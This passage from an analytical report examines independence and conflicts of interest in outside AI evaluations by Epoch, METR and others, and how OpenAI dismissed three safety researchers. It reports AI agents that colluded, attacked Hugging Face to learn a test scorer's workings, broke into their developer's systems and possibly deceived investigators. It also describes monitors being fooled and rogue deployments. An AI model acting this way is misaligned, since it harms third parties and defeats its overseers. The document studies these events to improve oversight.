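One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written promise would be much more reassuring than an unwritten one. The mathematician said it would still be hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept it, and that in their experience people often train on test data without noticing. Another reader replied that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower later produced evidence that the company had broken it.

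Writing a promise down can settle what counts as a violation, though it cannot reveal one. An oral promise may be legally binding, but the people who made it can remember it differently or leave without telling their successors. Besiroglu described the oral promise about FrontierMath as covering "model training", and readers could not tell whether the two sides also meant it to rule out repeated testing during development.

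Epoch and OpenAI were more careful about protecting OpenAI's interests. Epoch needed written permission to share the problems, and its contract restricted what it could say about its funder. But Epoch relied on a verbal agreement for the protection that mattered most to the benchmark's credibility.

### Which faults disclosure would have cured

Critics often did not distinguish between three faults that need different remedies: the secrecy about funding, OpenAI's access to the problems, and the reliance on an unwritten promise.

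Early disclosure alone would have resolved the secrecy about funding. Mathematicians needed to know about the funding before they agreed to write problems, and readers needed to know when Epoch published its first results. The acknowledgment in December came too late for the mathematicians whose work OpenAI already had.

With disclosure, contributors could have declined to take part and readers could have treated OpenAI's scores with more caution, but OpenAI would still have had the answers. To remove that advantage, Epoch would have had to keep the solutions to itself, or at least hold back enough problems for a separate test.

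Besiroglu's disclosure of the unwritten promise mainly let readers see how weak the protection was. It did not make the promise clearer or easier to enforce. A written term covering every use of the problems during development would have been better, with a held-out set to provide some evidence of whether OpenAI was complying.

### What changed afterwards

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting the FrontierMath contributors individually to answer their concerns.

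In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3, which scored around 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) noted that the two tests may have used different setups or different versions of the model. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI misused the problems.

Epoch withheld more from OpenAI when it added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch uses for testing, while Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) at least once, but only three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11%). One would expect the opposite if OpenAI's access had helped. With so few problems, the difference could easily be luck, and it cannot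 settle what happened with o3, but it gave readers some evidence besides OpenAI's word.

In 2026 Epoch also evaluated Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that helps mathematicians with research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. Readers still have to trust that the developers didn't look, since the questions presumably passed through Google's servers.

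Because the problems were secret, outside mathematicians could not check them for mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That left 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. A sponsor that can read the problems can help find such errors, but it also has an interest in which problems are kept.

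Epoch now discloses on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them a data audit, and work with other developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

Epoch publishes the size of most large donations, such as $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not what companies pay it. One LessWrong user estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems when OpenAI had commissioned 300. Readers can now see that Epoch works with OpenAI, but not how much of its income comes from the company.

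## METR's Frontier Risk Report and what the companies could withhold

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see confidential information about how the companies used them. METR published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR had more freedom than Epoch, whose contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI as FrontierMath's funder. In the report's executive summary, METR explained what the companies could withhold and how its wish to stay on good terms with them had affected its decisions.

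The pilot covered AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers increasingly use them for their own research and engineering, but outsiders know little about this internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer could understate the risks of an internal model if nobody else can check its account. The paper describes METR's report as the first assessment of these risks across several companies.

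### How the pilot worked

Evaluators usually test one model shortly before its release, so they can miss a model that a company uses only internally. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR set out a plan to instead assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, then combine the results into public reports on the industry.

The pilot's assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A common period has an advantage over reviews that each company schedules for itself, because a company that chooses the timing can wait until it expects a good result. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of selection in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the institute GovAI.

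Each company gave METR access to its best internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works). The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR combined the answers with public documents and its own tests.

Some evidence came from a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company, posing as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said it hoped to explore similar projects with other companies.

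METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have details removed or anonymized. METR used the approved material to write the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. One week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, but it made minor edits after reading their comments.

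The companies therefore had much more control over the evidence than over the conclusions. For example, a company could stop METR from publishing the share of agent activity that its monitors covered, but it had no right to approve the overall judgement METR reached after seeing that figure.

METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluations for approval. Such arrangements did not end immediately. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They reported that the company had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed.

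In the pilot, METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could start one that would survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

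### Leaving without anyone knowing

A company could silently leave the pilot any time before it approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before asking for this approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

This could mislead readers. Suppose five companies, A to E, join a pilot, and an evaluator stages 100 attacks on each company's monitoring software. The monitors miss 10 attacks at company A, 15 at B, 20 at C, 25 at D and 80 at E. After reading its private report, E leaves, and the evaluator publishes the other four companies' results without mentioning E.

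Every number in the published report is correct, but the average has fallen from 30 missed attacks to 17.5, and the worst result from 80 to 25. Readers would see the same report if only A, B, C and D had joined, so they cannot tell from the results that anyone is missing.

Readers who know about the exit option can try to allow for it. Suppose a reader correctly guesses that any company that left would have missed about 80 attacks. The expected worst result rises from 25 to 30.5 if the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company left, and to 52.5 if the reader thinks the chance is 50%. The published report does not help the reader choose between these estimates.

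A company might also leave for reasons unrelated to its results, such as the staff time required or a dispute over security. Readers would then have less evidence, but the company's absence wouldn't necessarily make the industry look safer than it is.

In its executive summary, METR named four participants but did not say whether any other company had started taking part. This could be unfair to developers that never joined, because readers may wonder whether they left. METR could confirm that each of them never joined, but then refusing to comment on a particular company would suggest that it had joined and left.

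A silent exit would weaken METR's reassuring conclusion more than its alarming one. If a company with worse results had left, agents at the remaining companies could still plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but readers could not assume that the missing company would be able to shut one down. METR would know about that company and could avoid a false claim about the whole industry, but an accurate statement about the four named companies could still leave readers too optimistic about the rest.

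The option to withdraw may have mattered even if no company used it. While METR was discussing redactions, a company that had not yet approved any material could withdraw and keep its evidence out of the report. METR did not report that any company threatened to do this, but the possibility gave it a reason not to argue over small deletions.

Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would tell readers more. A company could block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. In the invented example, readers would know that E had taken part and that its results were missing. Many would suspect the results were bad, which would give companies with decent results a reason to stay, but the clause might also deter some companies from joining.

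METR could instead publish only how many companies started and how many finished. This would warn readers about a missing result without naming anyone, although people might guess which company it was because there are so few leading developers. Charnock and colleagues favour a stricter rule guaranteeing that developers cannot block the findings.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The four original companies would then find it harder to drop out unnoticed, since readers would see that a name was missing. A new company could still join and withdraw in secret.

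### Redactions and unflattering claims

METR let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. METR said in the report that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. It acknowledged that unmarked redactions also removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims.

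Such details can matter to readers even when the conclusion does not depend on them. Suppose METR has four examples of agents hiding their mistakes, and a company deletes the most vivid one. The other three still support the conclusion, so METR need not mention the deletion. But readers may take the problem less seriously than METR's staff, who have seen the deleted example.

Unmarked redactions also make gaps harder to interpret. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to reports that companies write about themselves, recommends that companies explain why they left out a type of evidence. Otherwise readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from something nobody assessed. Readers of METR's report can face the same problem. If the report does not give the failure rate of a company's monitors, the company may have removed the figure, or nobody may have measured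 it.

An evaluator can describe what it redacted without revealing the confidential details. In an online comment on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that these removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. In the pilot, METR did not list the deletions it considered less important.

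METR had clearer terms for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up too.

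METR also admitted that its relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions in the pilot. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, so it presumably accepted some that it would have challenged if it had worried less about the companies' goodwill.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, but METR did not say whether it had held flattering claims to the same standard. If an evaluator applies that standard only to unflattering claims, its report will favour the companies even if nothing in it is false.

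METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. A good argument for this is that the companies had not all undergone the same tests. Anthropic had let a METR researcher attack its monitoring software from the inside, which gave METR a better chance of finding weaknesses there. A ranking could have punished Anthropic for being more open. But without one, customers and regulators find it harder to tell which company most needs to improve, and the company with the worst safeguards faces less pressure to fix them.

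METR explained these choices, and the silent exit, by saying that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. A reader commenting on METR's online summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Companies still benefit from being evaluated, because they can point to outside scrutiny and they learn about faults in their own systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that METR had found in its monitoring.

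### What readers can correct for

METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, but warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

Because METR admits all this, readers can work out the likely direction of any bias. A company is more likely to leave after a bad result than a good one, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has more reason to soften criticism than praise. Readers can therefore be more cautious about the reassuring parts of the report and avoid treating the lack of comparisons as a sign that the four companies are equally safe.

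Readers still cannot tell how much to correct for what was left out. METR wrote that "a number of" details were missing and that it left out unflattering claims in "some cases", but its summary gave no totals. One weak criticism missing from a 300-page report would hardly matter, but 20 might change a reader's view of a company. Without revealing any of the content, METR could have published how many redactions companies requested, how many it contested and how many they withdrew.

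Even with these totals, readers would have to rely on METR's opinion that its relationships had not distorted its conclusions. Staff who had become slightly too lenient towards the companies might also be too lenient when judging how those relationships had affected their work. Hamlin's self-imposed limit in the Kensington bankruptcies had the same weakness.

An outside reviewer with no ties to the companies could read the private reports and redacted passages in confidence, then tell the public whether METR's conclusions reflected them fairly. The companies would have to agree to this before the assessment began, and the agreement would need to cover any company that later left. They might object to sharing secrets with another person, but the reviewer would need access only to what METR had already written about the companies, not to their models or offices.

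## The Hugging Face investigation and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed

METR's next large investigation concerned a single incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 of the company's agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

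OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined them on a contract with METR. They published their report on 26 August. About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for the investigation, and two of his colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

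### The terms of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation on 29 July, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

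OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used without permission during training since May, and the part of their break-in to OpenAI's own computer systems that took place after 13 July. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, criticised the narrow scope in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the break-in at OpenAI probably revealed more about how serious the incident was.

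The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers and could ask for more data. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time available, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warned that it often accepted the rogue agents' view of events and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

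OpenAI first invited them for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts the company had selected and received about 200 more, but wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They then took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in their transcripts, which suggested that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and got a similar result. It invited them back for 15 and 16 August and shared about 1,200 transcripts. With the final set, they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that produced them.

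Showing drafts to OpenAI therefore helped the investigators get better evidence, but the extra visits depended on the company's goodwill. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish a much weaker report or none at all.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after reading the company's comments. They stood by their conclusions but admitted that they made some decisions partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

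OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

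### From the leak inquiry to the dismissals

Much of the chronology comes from the same article, which relies partly on interviews with the dismissed researchers.

- Summer 2026: Greenblatt drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
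- August: Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.
- 1 September: The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
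- Later in September: an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Security officers called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The officers saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.
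- About a week later: OpenAI dismissed the three at simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings.
- 1 October: the Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).
- 8 October: Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, appealed to the groups that oversee safety at the company.
- 9 October: OpenAI defended the dismissals in a post on X.
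- Late October: the Journal reported that METR had since hired Greenblatt.

### Two accounts of the same dismissals

Both sides agree that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, that he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's internal Slack, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They disagree about what the three researchers did wrong, if anything, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

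OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a note that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

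All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. In an open letter, they deny being the source for The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

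Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets. Both say OpenAI leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

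Korbak's account has become more specific over time. In a post of 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not specified what he had said or done, or when. He later told the Journal about the unsanctioned channels. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI objected to his use of Signal without citing a particular message.

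OpenAI gave Wang a different reason. She says the company dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it had not done so. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. Her explanation covers one email, but the accusation she describes was about repeated access. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

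OpenAI's accusation and the researchers' denial could both be true. An employee can break a rule about handling information by using a forbidden app, even if the messages contain nothing secret. OpenAI's statement that the three mishandled information therefore does not necessarily mean that they shared secrets. However, in its first report, the Journal cited unnamed people and said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

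The researchers believe the official reasons were a pretext. Associated Press (2026) quotes Balesni's view that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. All three had been outspoken. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he could say so.

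Public criticism alone probably doesn't explain the dismissals, because 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition, according to the letter. The researchers' claim is more plausible in a narrower form, that OpenAI may have been quicker to see ordinary informality as disloyalty because it came from people who were already causing difficulties. All three had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, and Korbak had also wanted METR to have more access. But security officers could also have found serious misconduct unrelated to those disagreements.

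The public cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the Signal messages may no longer exist. The Information's source is also unknown. Greenblatt told the Journal that he did not leak any confidential information to the site and never shares such information with reporters.

### Whether permission to talk covers every channel

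Permission to talk to someone may not specify what the two people can discuss, which documents they can share or which app they can use. These gaps were more likely to matter because Greenblatt had several roles. He was investigating the Hugging Face attack while campaigning for limits on future models. His employer, Redwood, also had a researcher at OpenAI for a separate review of its monitoring software, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

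Suppose an engineer has permission to explain to an investigator how the company selected some transcripts. Later in the same chat, the two start discussing whether the company's next model will have readable reasoning. The investigator is still an approved contact, but the engineer's permission may not cover the new topic.

The researchers can argue that anyone whose job involves working with an outsider may assume that common ways of contacting that person are acceptable. They wrote that they had followed OpenAI's working norms at the time. If managers knew about the Signal chats and did not object, a sudden dismissal would be hard to justify, but no public account establishes whether managers knew.

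OpenAI can reply that the app mattered because the terms of the investigation let investigators read the agents' logs only in the company's offices, and an employee could get around that restriction by photographing a log and sending it over Signal. The company could not check private chats for this without access to people's phones. A rule against discussing confidential work on private apps would therefore make sense even if every message so far had been harmless.

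On 1 August, OpenAI itself chose to send the investigators their unfinished draft and supporting material, using accounts outside the company, so that they could keep editing.

Permission to talk to an evaluator should not automatically cover sending confidential material over a private app. Using Signal to arrange a meeting or discuss a published paper doesn't involve sharing such material, so a company that wants to ban this too should say so clearly. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but its public note does not quote them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they covered such messages.

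### What disappearing messages protect and destroy

Signal's disappearing messages setting deletes messages after a period users choose. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. It limits what a thief or hacker can learn from a stolen phone, and it also stops an employer from later reading what an employee told an evaluator in confidence.

The protection was incomplete in this case because the officers could still see that some of the researchers had chats with Greenblatt and had turned on the setting. An employee who needs to hide the existence of a conversation as well as its contents would need further protection.

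The setting also destroys evidence that OpenAI might need to prove that someone shared a secret, or that the researchers might need to show that they discussed only permitted subjects. Balesni may still have the document he says he cleaned before sharing, but that would not show what he and Greenblatt said about it.

The more innocent employees use disappearing messages, the weaker the setting is as evidence of a leak. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked a secret, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 80% of innocent employees use them too, finding the setting raises the chance that this employee is a leaker to only about 11%. If only 10% do, the chance rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but if Korbak is right about how common the setting is, it is weak evidence of a leak.

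OpenAI could object to the setting without treating it as evidence of a leak. The company was investigating an attack by its own agents on another business, so it had good reason to keep a record of what its staff told outside investigators. Requiring staff to keep messages about the investigation for, say, a year would have done this, but the rule would need an exception for employees reporting misconduct, who may have legal protection.

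### Whether a contact log would have helped

A simple log could have settled some of these disputes. After each technical conversation, the employee would take about a minute to record the date, the people involved, the subject, the app used and any documents shared. The employee might write that an engineer explained by phone how the company had selected some transcripts, but sent no files.

The log would have helped Korbak and Balesni if it showed that they had told OpenAI about the Signal chats at the time and that nobody had objected. If the officers had found chats that the log did not mention, OpenAI could have pointed to a specific breach without publishing the secret it was trying to protect.

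A log would not reveal a deliberate leak, because the leaker would leave that conversation out. It would also do little to resolve Wang's case, which concerned an internal email account. The email system's records would be more useful there, since they might show how often she had opened the executive's messages.

Wijk and colleagues published something close to a log of their formal exchanges with OpenAI, giving the dates of their visits, drafts and data requests, and of OpenAI's comments. Readers can follow how the evidence improved, but the record does not cover informal conversations with individual employees, which the dismissals were about.

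If the company held a complete log, it could also see which employees had spoken to an evaluator in confidence. It would be better for the company to log authorised technical work and for the evaluator to keep a separate record of confidential interviews.

### METR's decision to hire Greenblatt

Greenblatt's move from Redwood to METR does not cast much doubt on the August report. He was already working for METR under contract at the time, and neither organisation builds the models under investigation. If he hoped for a permanent job at METR, that gave him a reason to please METR rather than OpenAI, and METR wanted a good investigation.

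The move matters more for METR's later work with OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI's officers suspected Greenblatt of leaking company secrets. OpenAI might now dismiss a critical METR finding as hostile, or METR might avoid criticism to prove itself trustworthy to OpenAI. METR could keep Greenblatt out of its OpenAI assessments for a time, or at least tell readers whether he worked on them.

METR probably would not have offered Greenblatt a job if it believed he had leaked confidential information, since companies would then be less willing to share secrets with it. But the offer does not establish that METR thought he was innocent, because the public does not know whether METR saw any of OpenAI's evidence. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

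Hiring one of the three OpenAI researchers would have raised a more difficult question, because an employee who hopes to work for an evaluator has a reason to help it, perhaps by sharing more than the employer permits. Moves from an evaluator to a developer can matter too. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which agreed in November to assess OpenAI. He had left OpenAI by then. If he had stayed, Apollo would have been assessing a company where one of its founding members worked on safety.

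### The effect on other employees

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang warned on X that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Both had an interest in saying this, and neither said how many people had become more cautious. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest choice is to say less to every evaluator.

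This could weaken later investigations. The August investigators relied on nine OpenAI researchers who were willing to explain the data and give their impressions of the agents. If researchers like these answered only the exact question they were asked, or consulted a lawyer first, evaluators might miss problems they did not already know to ask about.

However, if the three did mishandle important secrets, dismissing them could make OpenAI more comfortable giving evaluators access. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, and a company that cannot stop its own staff from leaking may give outsiders less access. This benefit depends on staff knowing what they can share, because otherwise they may also avoid the conversations that OpenAI wants them to have.

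OpenAI has said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That can protect the people involved, but all three had already discussed their cases publicly, and Balesni had invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI is also cautious because of its experience with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action it fired him for, and Mowshowitz thinks telling him made OpenAI look worse.

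Mowshowitz also argues that statements of support for open debate alone will not reassure staff, because OpenAI would make them whether or not it meant them. Employees would learn more from what happens to the next person who criticises the company or works closely with an evaluator. OpenAI could also let an independent lawyer examine the evidence in confidence and report whether it supported the dismissals, though the three researchers would have to trust the choice of lawyer.

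### The request for written rules

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues mainly recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

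An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. But staff can know that the company agrees they should talk to outsiders and still not know which conversations are allowed.

The closest thing to published rules came with the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz, these limit whom the assessors may talk to. Under OpenAI's attestation rule, Apollo also needs confirmation from the company or independent evidence before it publishes what employees tell it. These terms cover what assessors may do with an employee's information, but not whether employees in other teams may message an evaluator on Signal, or what happens if a permitted conversation moves to a new subject. OpenAI may have given its staff fuller rules without publishing them.

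Useful rules would specify who can approve outside contact and which subjects, documents and apps each approval covers. They would set out how long staff must keep messages and what to do after an honest mistake, such as opening the wrong email. They would also explain how staff who believe the company is hiding a danger can speak to an evaluator without their manager's knowledge.

Written rules would limit OpenAI as well as its staff. If the company had banned Signal in writing, it could more easily have justified dismissing someone for using it. But if it had also told staff in writing that they were free to talk to METR, dismissing someone for talking to METR too much would have been much harder.

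## Anthropic's terms for METR and Accenture

On 15 October 2026, two weeks after news of the OpenAI dismissals broke, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Under the terms, Anthropic's employees should generally share information with METR in conversations unless it falls into one of a few excluded categories. Korbak and his colleagues had asked OpenAI for a similar rule. METR pays for its own work, while Anthropic pays Accenture, the embedded evaluator it had announced a month earlier.

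### What METR can see and publish

Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of a model).

METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's prior approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples, so there may be others. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations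 of the work.

Reuters gives no end date for the arrangement and does not say how much notice Anthropic must give before withdrawing access. If Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, METR has the same reason to avoid offending Anthropic that it admitted to in its Frontier Risk Report. A fixed term would weaken that reason, at least until renewal came up.

METR has less to lose financially. It says it is funded mainly by donations and cannot accept any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* records an August 2026 announcement of about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Without Anthropic, METR would lose access and free use of the company's models, but not its income. Some critics still doubt its independence. AFP names David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, among those who point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors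 and staff.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that METR's team of six is too small to audit a frontier AI company. Large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, he says, whereas METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

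A separate METR study at Anthropic, on how fast the company's research was speeding up, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six people working full time could put in the same hours in about five weeks, so they might manage ten such studies a year. That would leave most of the company unexamined, but it could be enough to investigate the most serious risks if METR chooses the subjects.

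### What an employee has to decide before answering

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that employees can share almost everything except user data, legal material and information about model architecture.

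Suppose a METR researcher asks an engineer why a team ended a sabotage test after two days instead of the planned five. At a company where staff need permission to discuss each subject, the engineer has to work out whether anyone has approved discussing this test. The safe choice is to ask a manager, who may be the person who ended it. Under Anthropic's rule, the engineer only has to check whether the answer contains anything from the excluded categories. If the team was behind schedule, the engineer can say so immediately, even if it's embarrassing.

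Suppose the researcher asks how the layers of the next model connect to each other. The engineer should decline and explain that the question is about architecture, so neither of them has to guess whether the refusal is about a trade secret or a safety problem.

Some answers will mix the two kinds of information. For example, if the team stopped the test because customer records had accidentally got into it, the engineer could give that reason without showing the researcher the records.

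Openness by default also makes refusals more informative. Where employees need permission to talk, most will stay silent about most things, so an evaluator learns little from silence. At Anthropic, an engineer who won't discuss a cancelled test is departing from the norm, and METR can ask why. But employees are encouraged to talk, not required to, so a nervous one can still claim to be too busy.

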